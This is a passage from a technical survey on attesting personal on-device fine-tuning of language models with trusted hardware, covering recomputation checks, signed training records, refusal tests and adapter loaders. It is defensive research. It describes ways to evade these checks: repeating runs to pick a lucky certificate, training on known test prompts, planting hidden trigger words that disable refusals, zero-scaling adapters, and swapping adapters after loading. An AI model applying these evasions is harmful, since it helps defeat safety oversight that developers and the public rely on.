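The number format also affects how well recomputation can detect tampering. Jin and colleagues used recomputation to check a model's ordinary answers as well as its training. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding differences in the answers were often about as large as deliberate changes that altered the output, so no limit could separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Bfloat16 was less of a problem for checking training, because planting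 a backdoor directly in the weights required changes far larger than the rounding error.

### Fitting the check into limited memory

Ge and colleagues' TEE had 512 GB of memory, enough to hold a base model many times larger than theirs. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for cloud companies that fine-tune models for customers, and its TEE needs much less memory. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, for example four layers of the model over eight training steps. During training, the company stores the numbers that pass between blocks and commits to their hashes. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks at random and the TEE recomputes each one separately, so it never holds the whole model.

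This saves protected memory but uses a lot of ordinary storage. For LoRA training of an 8-billion-parameter model, AFTUNE added 16% to 17% to the training time and stored about 115 GB for 2,048 examples. At that rate, the 405 reviews would take about 23 GB per pass. A 3-billion-parameter model should need less, but probably still several gigabytes of temporary files.

Storing the weights outside the TEE also lets someone replace part of the model all at once, in a single block. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider changes 10% of the parameters in one step, checking half of the blocks detects this only 50% of the time. In Ge and colleagues' design, the TEE holds the trained weights, so a cheat can only change them gradually, through gradients that each stay within the cap. A device training an adapter could combine the two approaches by keeping the small adapter inside the TEE and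 recomputing the large base model a few layers at a time.

### Short runs and repeated attempts

Ge and colleagues accept that a few altered steps will go undetected, but argue that altering so few gains a company too little to be worthwhile. They simulated a company that alters 50 steps, at the points in the run where this helps most, to recover the accuracy lost to the noise. Accuracy rose by less than one point on every task except one, where it rose by 2.3. But the argument depends on the company's goal. In their worst-case analysis, a few altered steps aimed at exposing one person's data could multiply the privacy loss by hundreds. They did not test how many altered steps it takes to weaken a model's refusals.

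A personal run is also much shorter. In their language-model experiments, 50 steps were less than 1% of the run. Training on 400 messages in batches of eight, with three passes, takes only 150 steps, so 50 would be a third of the run. If as few as five altered steps could do real damage, the TEE would have to check each step with probability p = 0.45 to have a 95% chance of detecting the change. On a phone whose TEE took eight times as long per step as its GPU, those checks would take 3.6 times as long as the training itself. The 1.74-hour run on Geyko and colleagues' iPhone would then need more than six hours of checking, though the phone could do some of it during the training.

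The detection formula also covers only one attempt. Jin and colleagues expect a single detection to destroy a cloud company's reputation, which would be a strong deterrent. An owner at home loses only the hours the run took and can try again. With p = 0.1, someone who alters 10 steps gets a valid certificate after about three attempts on average. Altering 50 steps takes about 194 attempts, or two weeks of continuous training at 1.74 hours per attempt.

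To prevent this, the TEE has to record failures. Ge and colleagues suggest a permanent failure mark, which would let the verifier refuse later certificates from the same TEE. The owner must not be able to erase the mark by restoring an older copy of the storage. The TEE would also need to record the start of each run, since an owner could otherwise cut the power before a check finished. But a permanent mark would also penalize honest users whose processors happen to produce results that differ too much. Ge and colleagues aim for at most one false alarm per 1,000 honest runs. If a million phones each trained once a month, that rate would allow up to 1,000 wrongful lockouts a month.

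## VerifiableFL: signed records for filtering and training

Recomputing a training step can show that a processor did the arithmetic correctly on a batch of messages, but not that the messages had passed the filter or that nobody swapped the dataset between filtering and training. In VerifiableFL, the hardware signs a separate record for each step, and an auditor joins the records into a chain from the original data to the finished model. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the system, which was first described in December 2024 and has since been renamed.

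VerifiableFL is designed for companies that train a shared model by federated learning. One participant might skip a filter that removes personal information, by mistake or to save money, and the others couldn't tell. Claims about filtering are already common and hard to check. For example, OpenAI states in its GPT-5 documentation that it filtered the training data to reduce personal information, but outsiders can't verify this.

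### Two objections to ordinary attestation

An ordinary TEE measures its memory at startup, before any training. Guo and colleagues object that this measurement is hard to connect to the finished model. It usually leaves out the dataset, which may not be available yet, and it can't cover anything that happens later. An auditor with only this evidence would have to repeat the training and check that it produced the same model, but random variation normally prevents an exact match. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) raises the same objection, giving the example of an attacker who replaces a model's weights after the measurement. The training certificate described earlier partly addresses this problem, because the program adds hashes of the data and the adapter to the report at the end of the run.

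The other objection is that researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs, often through side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing or memory traffic. In Intel's SGX, the quoting enclave keeps the attestation key in protected memory, so a leak there can expose the key. AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE for virtual machines on servers, keeps its root signing key in a separate security processor. But software often uses the root key to certify a second key, which it keeps in the TEE's memory.

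Suppose a participant's TEE proves that it is running the approved program and then opens an encrypted connection to send its update. If the participant can read the connection's session key through a side channel, they can send any update they like, and the server will attribute it to the approved program, even though the attestation was genuine.

### Protecting integrity without secrecy

Guo and colleagues propose the exclave, a protected environment that prevents outsiders from changing its code or data but not from reading them. The machine's operator can read everything in it but cannot forge a record. The only secret the design depends on is the signing key, which stays in the security processor. An earlier design, sealed-glass proofs, also let the operator look inside, but it used SGX and so depended on a key in protected memory.

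This arrangement suits personal training better than it suits most other uses of TEEs. The phone's owner already has the messages, so an exclave reveals nothing new to the owner. Malware that controls the operating system could read the messages during training, though it could probably read them in the message store anyway. The developer gives up more, because an exclave can't hide the weights of a filter or the base model from the owner. Spot checks would also need care, because an owner who could read a stored random seed could predict which steps the exclave would check.

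The exclave needs a safe way to request signatures. A SEV-SNP virtual machine protects its requests to the security processor with a key in its own memory, and anyone who obtained that key could make requests as that machine. Guo and colleagues propose replacing the key with a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can access. They expect this to be feasible because SEV-SNP already enforces similar rules for another type of page. But AMD's firmware is proprietary, and nobody has made the change.

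Their prototype instead uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in many PCs. It runs in the same virtual machine as the exclave, at a higher privilege level, and the security processor attests to its signing key at start-up. Because a virtual TPM is software, its key is another secret in the TEE's memory, and a side channel that exposed it would allow the kind of forgery that exclaves are meant to prevent. Guo and colleagues call the prototype's guarantees slightly weaker, and their experiments are better evidence of the design's speed than of its security.

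### What each record contains

For every step, the security processor signs an exclave data record:

record = Sign( code measurement, H( inputs, outputs ) )

The inputs and outputs are lists of named hashes, such as a hash of the training data or of the model's weights. A component inside the exclave monitors what the program reads, receives and returns. It hashes each item and sends a hash of the complete list for signing.

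The training certificate contains a similar statement about a whole run. With separate records, a laptop could filter the messages and a phone could train on them days later. The developer could also approve a new filter without rebuilding the training program.

The hardware still measures the program only at the start, so if a malformed message hijacked the program while it was running, the hardware would sign whatever hashes the hijacked program supplied. A control-flow log like Sentinel's could reveal the hijacking but couldn't replace the data hashes because, as Guo and colleagues point out, two runs with identical control flow produce different models if their datasets differ.

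The dataset appears in the record as the salted root hash described earlier. For four blocks of messages, the tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree, looks like this:

h₁ = H(block 1), h₂ = H(block 2), h₃ = H(block 3), h₄ = H(block 4)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

When the program reads block 3, the exclave hashes it, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the answer with the root. If someone has changed block 3 since the owner committed to the data, the answer will not match the root. A tree with 1,024 blocks needs only ten combining steps per block. The exclave can therefore read from an untrusted disk one block at a time, without first loading and hashing everything. VerifiableFL does this with dm-verity, a standard Linux feature. In the tests, dm-verity reduced sequential reading speed by 62%.

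Four hundred messages fit easily in memory, so a phone could hash them all at once. A tree would still be useful if the owner later wanted to show an auditor one message and keep the rest private. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggest using a tree this way in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. To reveal block 3, the owner would send the block with h₄ and h₁₂. Every block would need its own secret salt so that the auditor couldn't guess block 4 from h₄.

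### An audit of one personal adapter

Suppose an owner has 412 messages. The filter removes 12, the training program trains an adapter on the other 400, and a third program scales the adapter's weights down to keep them within a limit. An honest run produces three records, shown here with hashes shortened to four characters:

| Step | Code | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 83c1 | All messages 7a41; filter weights 09d2 | Filtered messages e3b8 |
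| Train | f52e | Base model 51fc; filtered messages e3b8 | Raw adapter 2c90 |
| Constrain | 1d77 | Raw adapter 2c90 | Final adapter b617 |

The auditor then does the following:

1. Check each signature and discard any record that fails.
2. Compare each code hash with the approved list.
3. Link two records wherever the output hash of one appears among the inputs of the other. Here e3b8 links filtering to training, and 2c90 links training to the constraint.
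4. Compare the resulting graph with the one that the approved procedure should produce.
5. Compare the hashes of the base model and the filter weights, which no record lists as an output, with the developer's reference values.

The hash of the original messages, 7a41, has no reference value. It fixes whatever the owner supplied, including any invented messages.

If the owner skips the filter, the training record lists 7a41 as its data. No filter record has 7a41 as an output, so the link between the records is missing. Running the filter but still training on the unfiltered data doesn't help, because no training record then lists the filter's output, e3b8, as its data. If the owner filters one dataset and trains on another, the training record contains a new hash, say d05a, which also matches no filter output. Replacing d05a with e3b8 in the record would invalidate the signature.

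A skipped constraint is harder to notice. The owner submits the raw adapter, 2c90, with two valid records and an unbroken link between them. The auditor notices the problem only if they know that a third record should follow. Guo and colleagues describe an equivalent case in federated learning, where a participant leaves out the step that adds noise for privacy.

The service that stores the records doesn't have to be trustworthy, since altering a record breaks its signature and withholding one leaves a gap. The hashes can still leak a little information. If the filter removes nothing and keeps the same salt, its input and output hashes are identical, and the developer learns that every message passed. Using a fresh salt for the output prevents this.

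A phone could also run all three steps in one approved program. The owner then couldn't skip any of them without changing the measurement, and there would be no graph to check. Separate records are worth the extra work mainly when the steps run at different times or on different machines.

### The cost of keeping records

Guo and colleagues tested the prototype on Microsoft's Azure cloud with four clients and ten rounds of federated learning. They trained six models, the largest being GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The total overhead compared with unprotected training was below 10% for GPT-2 and below 12% for every model. Ordinary confidential virtual machines already slowed GPT-2 training by up to 4%. Much of the rest came from running each exclave in its own virtual machine and sending the model back and forth between them. A single device that only had to pass along a 5.5 MB adapter should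 avoid most of that.

The filter was a 38-million-parameter classifier that detects toxic or abusive text. It took 257 seconds to filter each client's dataset, which added 2% to the time for GPT-2. Each client had a quarter of a collection of just over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), so the filter handled about 100,000 tokens per second on an H100, Nvidia's server GPU. A phone 1,000 times slower would filter 400 messages of 20 words each, or roughly 10,000 tokens, in under two minutes. The experiment measured the filter's speed and did not test whether filtered data keeps a model safe.

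Hashing and signing were also quick. A small virtual machine hashed 1 GB in 687 milliseconds and signed the result in 4 milliseconds. At that rate, hashing the adapter would take about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a 3-billion-parameter base model compressed to 4 bits per weight would take about a second. AMD's security processor returned a signed report in less than 7 milliseconds, so moving the signing to that processor would hardly change the total time.

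To test auditing, Guo and colleagues generated synthetic records for 100 clients over 1,000 rounds. The records took up 162 MB, and a four-core machine checked the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds. Checking a million personal adapters, with a handful of records each, might take the same machine several minutes, or longer if it had to verify a separate certificate chain for every phone.

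The tests ran the exclaves on AMD server processors and trained the language models on H100s, which have their own hardware protection. None used a phone or an ordinary PC. The threat model excludes physical attacks that extract keys from the security processor, on the grounds that they are expensive and require expertise. This exclusion is easier to accept when the hardware belongs to a company in a joint project than when it is someone's own phone.

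### Repeating a run until the result is right

Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that at least one execution of the code turned the listed inputs into the listed outputs, so a record doesn't rule out other executions. An owner could run the approved procedure 50 times, test each adapter on harmful requests, and submit the records for the one that refuses least. The other 49 runs would leave no gap in the graph, because the submitted records don't refer to them.

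Every claim in those records would be true, but the developer's safety evidence would no longer apply. Suppose experiments show that 5% of approved runs produce an unacceptable loss of refusals, and the developer tolerates that rate. An owner who makes 50 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% chance of getting at least one adapter with that loss.

Random variation between training runs on the same data seems fairly limited. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters with identical data and settings but five different random seeds, then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. The share varied most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that range may come from randomness in the test, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.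 *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the rates of harmful responses never differed by more than 0.023.

If results for different seeds follow a bell curve, a range of 0.09 among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. The worst of 100 runs would then be about 0.10 above the average. On the iPhone in Geyko and colleagues' experiment, 100 runs of 1.74 hours would take just over a week. This is a high estimate because it starts from the most extreme case.

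An owner who can repeat the procedure with different messages probably gains more than one who can only change the seed. When Fraser and colleagues kept the training questions but replaced the answers with ones written by the base model, harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. They concluded that the content or format of the data matters most.

### Counters, seeds and prior commitments

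A counter in the security processor would make repeated runs visible. Each record would include the run's number, so a developer who received the record of run 51 would know that 50 others had started. Like the failure mark for spot checks, the counter would have to survive resets, and it would have to count runs that the owner cut short. But a high number could result from cheating, from flat batteries that interrupted runs, or from several years of monthly updates, so the developer would need to set a limit that honest users rarely reach.

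A counter also misses practice runs on other machines. If the base model's weights are available, the owner can experiment on an ordinary computer and then make one attested run with the messages that worked best. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) accept the same limitation in *SciCheck*, a system for verifying scientists' training runs. The scientist posts a full plan to a tamper-evident ledger before each run, and the ledger keeps every plan and its verdict, including the failures, but it doesn't record anything the scientist tried before posting.

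Proof-of-execution schemes require an output to come from the program's most recent run. That wouldn't help here, because the owner can stop when the latest run is the one they want.

If the approved program fixes the random seed, training runs on the same messages differ only by rounding. But a seed that everyone knows in advance makes rehearsal easier, and a small change to the data may still produce a different result.

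Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), s )

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and s is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Changing one character in any example completely changes the training order. The formula is meant to stop a trainer from inventing a false dataset to explain an existing model, and it makes that much harder. It does little to limit repeated attempts, since s alone allows about 4.3 billion seeds. This freedom is deliberate, so that developers can run several experiments.

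Taking s out wouldn't solve the problem, because the owner could add a space to one message and get a new seed. If the formula used the salted data commitment, the owner could get one just by changing the salt. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a seed computed from earlier blocks of a blockchain and the trainer's identity. This leaves the trainer less choice, but an owner with two identities would still get two seeds.

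A prior commitment works better because the owner has to fix the data before learning the seed. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, have the trainer publish commitments to the dataset and only then set the training order from a public source of timestamped random bits. For a personal adapter, the developer could supply the randomness:

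1. The device sends its salted data commitment.
2. The developer stores the commitment and replies with a new nonce.
3. The approved program computes the seed as H(commitment, nonce) and trains on the committed data.
4. The developer accepts one adapter for that nonce.

The owner can ask for another nonce, but the developer can count the requests and refuse after the third. Because the developer's server keeps the count, the owner can't reset it and the phone needs no new hardware. The developer would have to stop people from opening extra accounts to get more attempts. An owner could also repeat the run with the same nonce and choose among results that differ by rounding, though these probably vary less than results from new seeds.

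This prevents the owner from picking a lucky seed, but the owner can still choose the data. Someone with a copy of the base model could try hundreds of datasets at home, with many seeds for each, and commit only to one that weakens refusals with nearly every seed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't protect against manipulated data. Keeping the base model's weights secret would make these trial runs harder, but a phone that trains the model has to store the weights, and an exclave lets the owner read them. A conventional TEE could hide the weights and force every trial run to happen inside it, where a counter would record each one, but this would work only as long as no side channel leaked the weights.

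## PAL*M and AttestLLM: linking the certificate to tests and to the adapter in use

A developer who has checked every record of a training run still doesn't know how the finished adapter responds to a harmful request, or which adapter the phone loads afterwards. The developer can have the hardware sign the result of a test of the adapter's behavior. Something on the device also has to check the adapter file, as it loads or while the model is running, to establish which adapter is in use.

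### From attested training to attested tests

Property attestation, an idea from 2004, gives a verifier evidence of some property of a system, whereas an ordinary measurement identifies a program. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to machine learning. A Python script inside an SGX enclave performs one operation, such as testing a model's accuracy, and hashes the inputs and outputs. SGX then signs the hashes together with the result. Every signed statement identifies the model by its hash, so a verifier can link a test to the training run that produced the model, much as hashes link the records in VerifiableFL's audit graph.

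The signatures added at most 0.35% to the time for training or accuracy tests, but the training itself was slow because it ran on an ordinary processor. A film-review classifier with fewer than 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, extended the method to language models. The system uses a protected virtual machine on an Intel TDX server with an Nvidia H100 GPU. It signs statements about preparing data, training, fine-tuning, compressing a model, testing it and answering prompts. This required a way to hash datasets too large for protected memory and a way to include the GPU in the evidence.

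### Hashing records in any order

When a dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, the program has to hash each record as it reads it from disk, because an attacker could change the file after an earlier check. But the program usually reads records in random order during training, and the result of an ordinary running hash depends on the order.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use an incremental multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. A function h turns each record into a large number. The program multiplies these numbers together and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime, q:

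MSH = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n) mod q

Suppose q is 101 and three records hash to 17, 45 and 62. Multiplying the first two hashes gives 765, which leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 101. Multiplying 58 by the third hash gives 3,596, which leaves 61. If the third record comes first, 62 × 17 = 1,054 leaves 44, and 44 × 45 = 1,980 leaves 61 again. If someone replaces the second record with one that hashes to 46, the result is 4. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it infeasible to find a different set of records with the same result.

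An attacker could still swap two records, supplying record 7 when the program requests record 3 and vice versa. The product would be the same, but the training order would change, which can affect the finished model. The program therefore hashes each record together with the number it requested, so a swap changes the product.

The tree of hashes in VerifiableFL also allows random access, and it reveals an altered block as soon as the program reads it. A multiset hash needs only one running value, but it reveals a change only when someone compares the final value with the expected one, and the program must read every record exactly once. A phone that holds all the messages in protected memory needs neither method.

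### Joining the processor's and the GPU's evidence

The GPU does most of the arithmetic, so evidence about the main processor alone would leave out most of the computation. The system combines the two as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, it exchanges keys with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. This ties all later traffic to that GPU.
2. The GPU signs a token that describes its firmware and settings, including whether its protected mode is on.
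3. The virtual machine runs the operation and hashes the inputs and outputs.
4. It puts these hashes into its own report, along with the GPU's token, the name of the operation and the verifier's challenge. Intel's quoting enclave signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the report against Intel's reference values and the token against Nvidia's. If someone has attached an unprotected GPU, there is no valid token.

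Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. It confirmed that the modeled protocol meets their security goals, but they modeled the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who reassigns the GPU. They also exclude side channels and physical attacks.

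They measured the extra time on GPT-2 and three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini). The percentages below are shares of total running time.

| Operation | Data in memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning the larger models with LoRA | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing general knowledge | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
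| Testing translation | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |

The multiset hash took about 2.5 milliseconds per record for every operation, so it accounted for most of the running time in quick jobs and little of it in slow ones. Hashing 400 messages would take about one second. The paper's abstract puts the overhead for common operations at under 11%, though two of the paper's results slightly exceed that. These figures come from server hardware, but they suggest that hashing and signing would add little to the time needed to test an adapter.

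### A refusal test with 500 prompts

None of those experiments tested refusals, but the same kind of signed statement would work. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests on a confidential model with confidential prompts. Applied to a personal adapter, the test would go like this:

1. The test program starts in the device's TEE, creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation.
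2. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts 500 harmful prompts with that key and sends them with a nonce.
3. The program loads and hashes the base model and the adapter, and collects an answer to each prompt.
4. A grader inside the TEE, probably another small model, counts the answers that should have been refusals.
5. The program deletes the prompts and answers, and the hardware signs the score with the nonce and the hashes of the test set, base model and adapter.
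6. The developer checks that the adapter's hash matches the one in the training certificate.

The developer receives a score and a hash but never sees the adapter or the owner's messages. The statement also has to cover the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, and the adapter's scale, a number that multiplies its effect. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* includes a control that loads the real adapter at a scale of zero, so the adapter has no effect. An owner who could choose the scale could do the same, and the unmodified base model's score would be reported as the adapter's.

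Suppose the adapter wrongly answers 15 of the 500 prompts. The rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 4.9% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. A developer who tolerates 5% could accept this result, but one who tolerates 4% couldn't be confident whether the true rate is above or below that limit. Narrowing the interval to about half a percentage point on each side would take roughly 4,500 prompts.

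The interval allows only for chance in the selection of prompts. If the grader found 15 harmful answers but misses one in five, the total is probably about 19, or 3.8%. The answers also vary when the model chooses its words at random. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts through the same compressed Llama model in three processor configurations and found toxic output in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases, differences they attribute to this randomness.

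The enclave, which used four processor cores and no GPU, handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version of the model on an unprotected GPU. Generating 500 answers of 100 tokens would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the GPU. Stopping each answer after 20 tokens would cut the enclave's time to an hour and a half, but would miss a model that starts with a refusal and then complies.

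### How the owner could learn the prompts

An owner who knows the 500 prompts can add 500 matching refusals to the training data, and the adapter will probably pass the test, whatever else it has learned. The prompts must therefore stay hidden from the owner of the machine that runs the test. An exclave would be unsuitable because it lets the owner read everything inside. Doing the arithmetic on an unprotected GPU would also be unsuitable, because the owner could read the prompts, or numbers that reveal them, in the GPU's memory.

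A conventional TEE can hide the prompts, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken TEE can leak confidential data. If every phone received the same 500 prompts, one compromised phone could spoil the test for all of them. The developer could instead draw each phone's 500 prompts from a pool of 50,000, so that one stolen set would expose only 1% of the pool.

The scores can also leak information about the test prompts. An owner could train a second adapter that refuses anything about weapons and take the same test again. If the number of wrong answers fell from 15 to nine, about six of the failed prompts probably concerned weapons. Reporting only a pass or fail would reveal less, but the developer would not learn the rate. Timing could also leak information, because refusals tend to be shorter than full answers. The program could hide this by spending the same time on every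 prompt, but the test would take longer.

Using new prompts for each test prevents the owner from gradually learning one set, but gives the owner more chances to get a lucky score. An adapter that answers 5% of harmful prompts has about a 2% chance of answering 15 or fewer out of 500. Over 50 tests with independent prompt sets, the chance of at least one such score is about 64%. For signed answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish expiring nonces, which makes it harder to pick a favourable run. The developer can cap the number of nonces for tests, as it can for training runs.

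### What a pass does not cover

A test of 500 prompts can easily miss a rare failure. An adapter that answers one in 1,000 harmful requests has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in the test. The owner could also train in a hidden trigger, such as a nonsense word that makes the adapter stop refusing. A test that never used the word would miss the trigger, however many prompts it contained.

Test results from single questions are also weak evidence of how the model will behave in a conversation that approaches a dangerous subject over 20 messages, or in a language missing from the test set. The results apply to only one adapter, so the phone has to repeat the test whenever it trains a new one.

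The training certificate is worth keeping even though the refusal test measures behaviour directly, because it covers some of what the test misses. A trigger has to come from the training data, which the approved filter examines and the refusal test does not. Without a certificate, the owner could also train the adapter anywhere, with any method, and tune it on thousands of public prompts until it refused the kind found in tests and little else.

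### AttestLLM: checking the model while it runs

Even a thorough test doesn't prevent the owner from submitting one adapter and using another. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem for device makers, who want to stop resellers from replacing a preinstalled language model with an unauthorised one. The system hides a watermark in the model and checks for it as the model generates text.

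To insert the watermark, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the weights of each layer so that, when the layer is given certain secret inputs, multiplying its output by a secret matrix produces a particular string of bits, on average 20 per layer. The adjustment happens in two stages, before and after compression, because compression would otherwise damage the watermark. In the experiments, the adjustment ran on a server with four GPUs.

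The language model runs in the phone's ordinary memory, and a protected virtual machine checks it:

1. After every 100 tokens, the protected machine picks a few layers at random.
2. The phone copies those layers into protected memory.
3. The protected machine runs each layer on its secret inputs and works out the bits.
4. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model and resets the device.

Between checks, a hypervisor monitors the memory pages that hold the model and blocks the program if they change. The system ran on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 GB of memory and Android 13, and it worked with six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. The checks accepted every watermarked model and rejected every model without a watermark. The system slowed text generation by 8% to 9% on average, while running the models entirely inside a TEE increased the time per token by 473% to 626%.

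Checking a few layers at a time can miss a partial replacement. If someone alters t of a model's L layers and each check examines k of them, the chance of escaping r checks is

P(escape) = [ C(L − t, k) / C(L, k) ]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four of 36 layers altered and four examined each time, an altered model escapes a single check 61% of the time. Over the ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation, the chance falls to 0.7%. But a harmful answer of 200 tokens would face only two checks and would escape both 37% of the time.

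### Millions of different adapters

As built, AttestLLM would block personal adapters, because Zhang and colleagues list adding a LoRA adapter among the attacks that the hypervisor should stop. The original watermark also might not survive personal training. When they fine-tuned every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 85% of the watermark bits still matched on average, but no layer matched completely, so every layer failed the check.

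A 32-layer model can carry a watermark of about 640 bits, more than enough to give a million people different watermarks, but inserting them is difficult. If the developer's server did it after each training run, the owner would have to upload the private adapter. If the phone did it, the watermarking program would have to run in the TEE and adjust every layer's weights after each update. The refusal test would then have to come last, because later changes to the weights would invalidate its result.

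It would be simpler to leave the shared base model unchanged and keep each adapter in a separate file. The TEE could check the base model's layers against one set of hashes common to all phones, and check the adapter against its own certificate. AttestLLM already copies whole layers into protected memory, and hashing them there would reveal any change to a fixed base model, so no watermark would be needed.

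The threat model fits a dishonest reseller better than a determined owner, who could install a modified operating system, as they could with Sentinel. The hypervisor relies on the operating system to report which memory pages hold the model, so the device might generate text using pages other than those that hold the certified model.

### A loader that accepts only certified adapters

A protected loader is a program in the TEE that rejects any adapter without a valid certificate. After auditing the training records and the test result, the developer signs a short approval containing the adapter's hash and scale, the base model's hash and an expiry date. The loader contains the developer's public key, so it can check the signature offline. Each owner would need a separate approval, but each phone has to store only its own.

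The loader must use the same bytes it checked. If it hashes a file on disk and then has other software reopen it, the owner can replace the file in between. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* avoids this on a server by reading the file into memory once, checking that copy and passing it directly to the model. This is easy for a 5.5 MB adapter. The expiry date prevents the owner from returning to an old adapter after the developer finds a fault in the filter, provided the loader can get the current date from somewhere other than the phone's clock.

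But the loader cannot protect an adapter after it leaves the TEE. If the model runs on an unprotected GPU, an owner who controls the operating system can overwrite the adapter a second later. Running the whole model inside the TEE prevents this but could make it much slower, as AttestLLM's comparison suggests. A hypervisor that guards the model's memory would be faster, but it protects the adapter only if the owner cannot alter the hypervisor.

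An online service may also want evidence that a particular answer came from the certified adapter. On the TDX server, signing a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model tripled the time it took, mainly because the system hashed the entire model first. Spread over 50 prompts, the overhead fell to 11% of the total time. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and using it for every answer. In their tests, each signature took less than 5 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 32 for a new attestation. A loader could safely reuse a key this way if the model stayed in protected memory between answers.

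### What the developer can withhold

When a check fails, the mildest response is to run the base model without the adapter. The owner loses personalisation but keeps a working assistant, which seems reasonable when the cause might be an expired approval or a failed update. AttestLLM instead resets the whole device, which would be hard to justify for a phone that someone depends on.

The developer can also refuse access to online services, such as web search or a larger model in the cloud. This is easy to enforce because the developer runs the servers and can ask for new evidence at every session. But the owner can use the certified adapter online and a different one offline. Withholding updates has a slower effect, because the old model continues to work and the penalty grows only as newer versions improve.

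A stronger measure is to distribute the base model in encrypted form and release the key only to an approved loader. Schnabl and colleagues apply a similar rule on servers, where the TEE receives an encrypted model and does not run it if its hash differs from the audited one. A phone that failed the check would not get the key and so could not run the model. The developer could also have the loader delete the key after a month unless the phone passed another check, so a phone that failed later would lose access too. But every phone has the same base model, so one person who extracts the decrypted weights can publish them for everyone else.

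Someone who already has usable base weights can skip attestation and run the model on any computer with enough memory. The developer can revoke an account or a signing key but cannot delete copies of the weights from other people's computers. The language models in the PAL*M and AttestLLM experiments, including Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen, are all available to download. Their developers could deny an uncertified owner online services or future models, but that owner could keep using the current model indefinitely.

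## Fine-tuning experiments: whether an approved procedure preserves refusals

A developer could test the training procedure once, on many people's data, and then accept any adapter whose certificate shows that the device followed the procedure, instead of requiring a slow refusal test for every new adapter. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) similarly suggested that a model's licence could require a particular training method or a certain set of safety examples in the training data, but they expected such terms to be hard to enforce. A training certificate would help with enforcement, but the required method also has to work on data that the developer has never seen.

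### Refusal loss from harmless data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further.

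A later experiment is closer to personal training because each model learned to imitate one individual. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on the dialogue and background of a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of 520 harmful requests, while the trained copies refused 74.8% on average. The results depended heavily on the character. Among ten examined more closely, the model trained as Queen Catherine refused 94.0% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Freddy Krueger, a horror-film killer, refused 23.5%.

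Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. In an experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on such data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on only school maths problems. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one model and dataset will hold for another.

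According to *DataShield* (2026), training on harmless data does not impair a model's ability to recognise harmful requests but makes it more compliant in general. If so, a message history full of obliging replies might weaken refusals more than one with a few violent jokes, though this is a guess.

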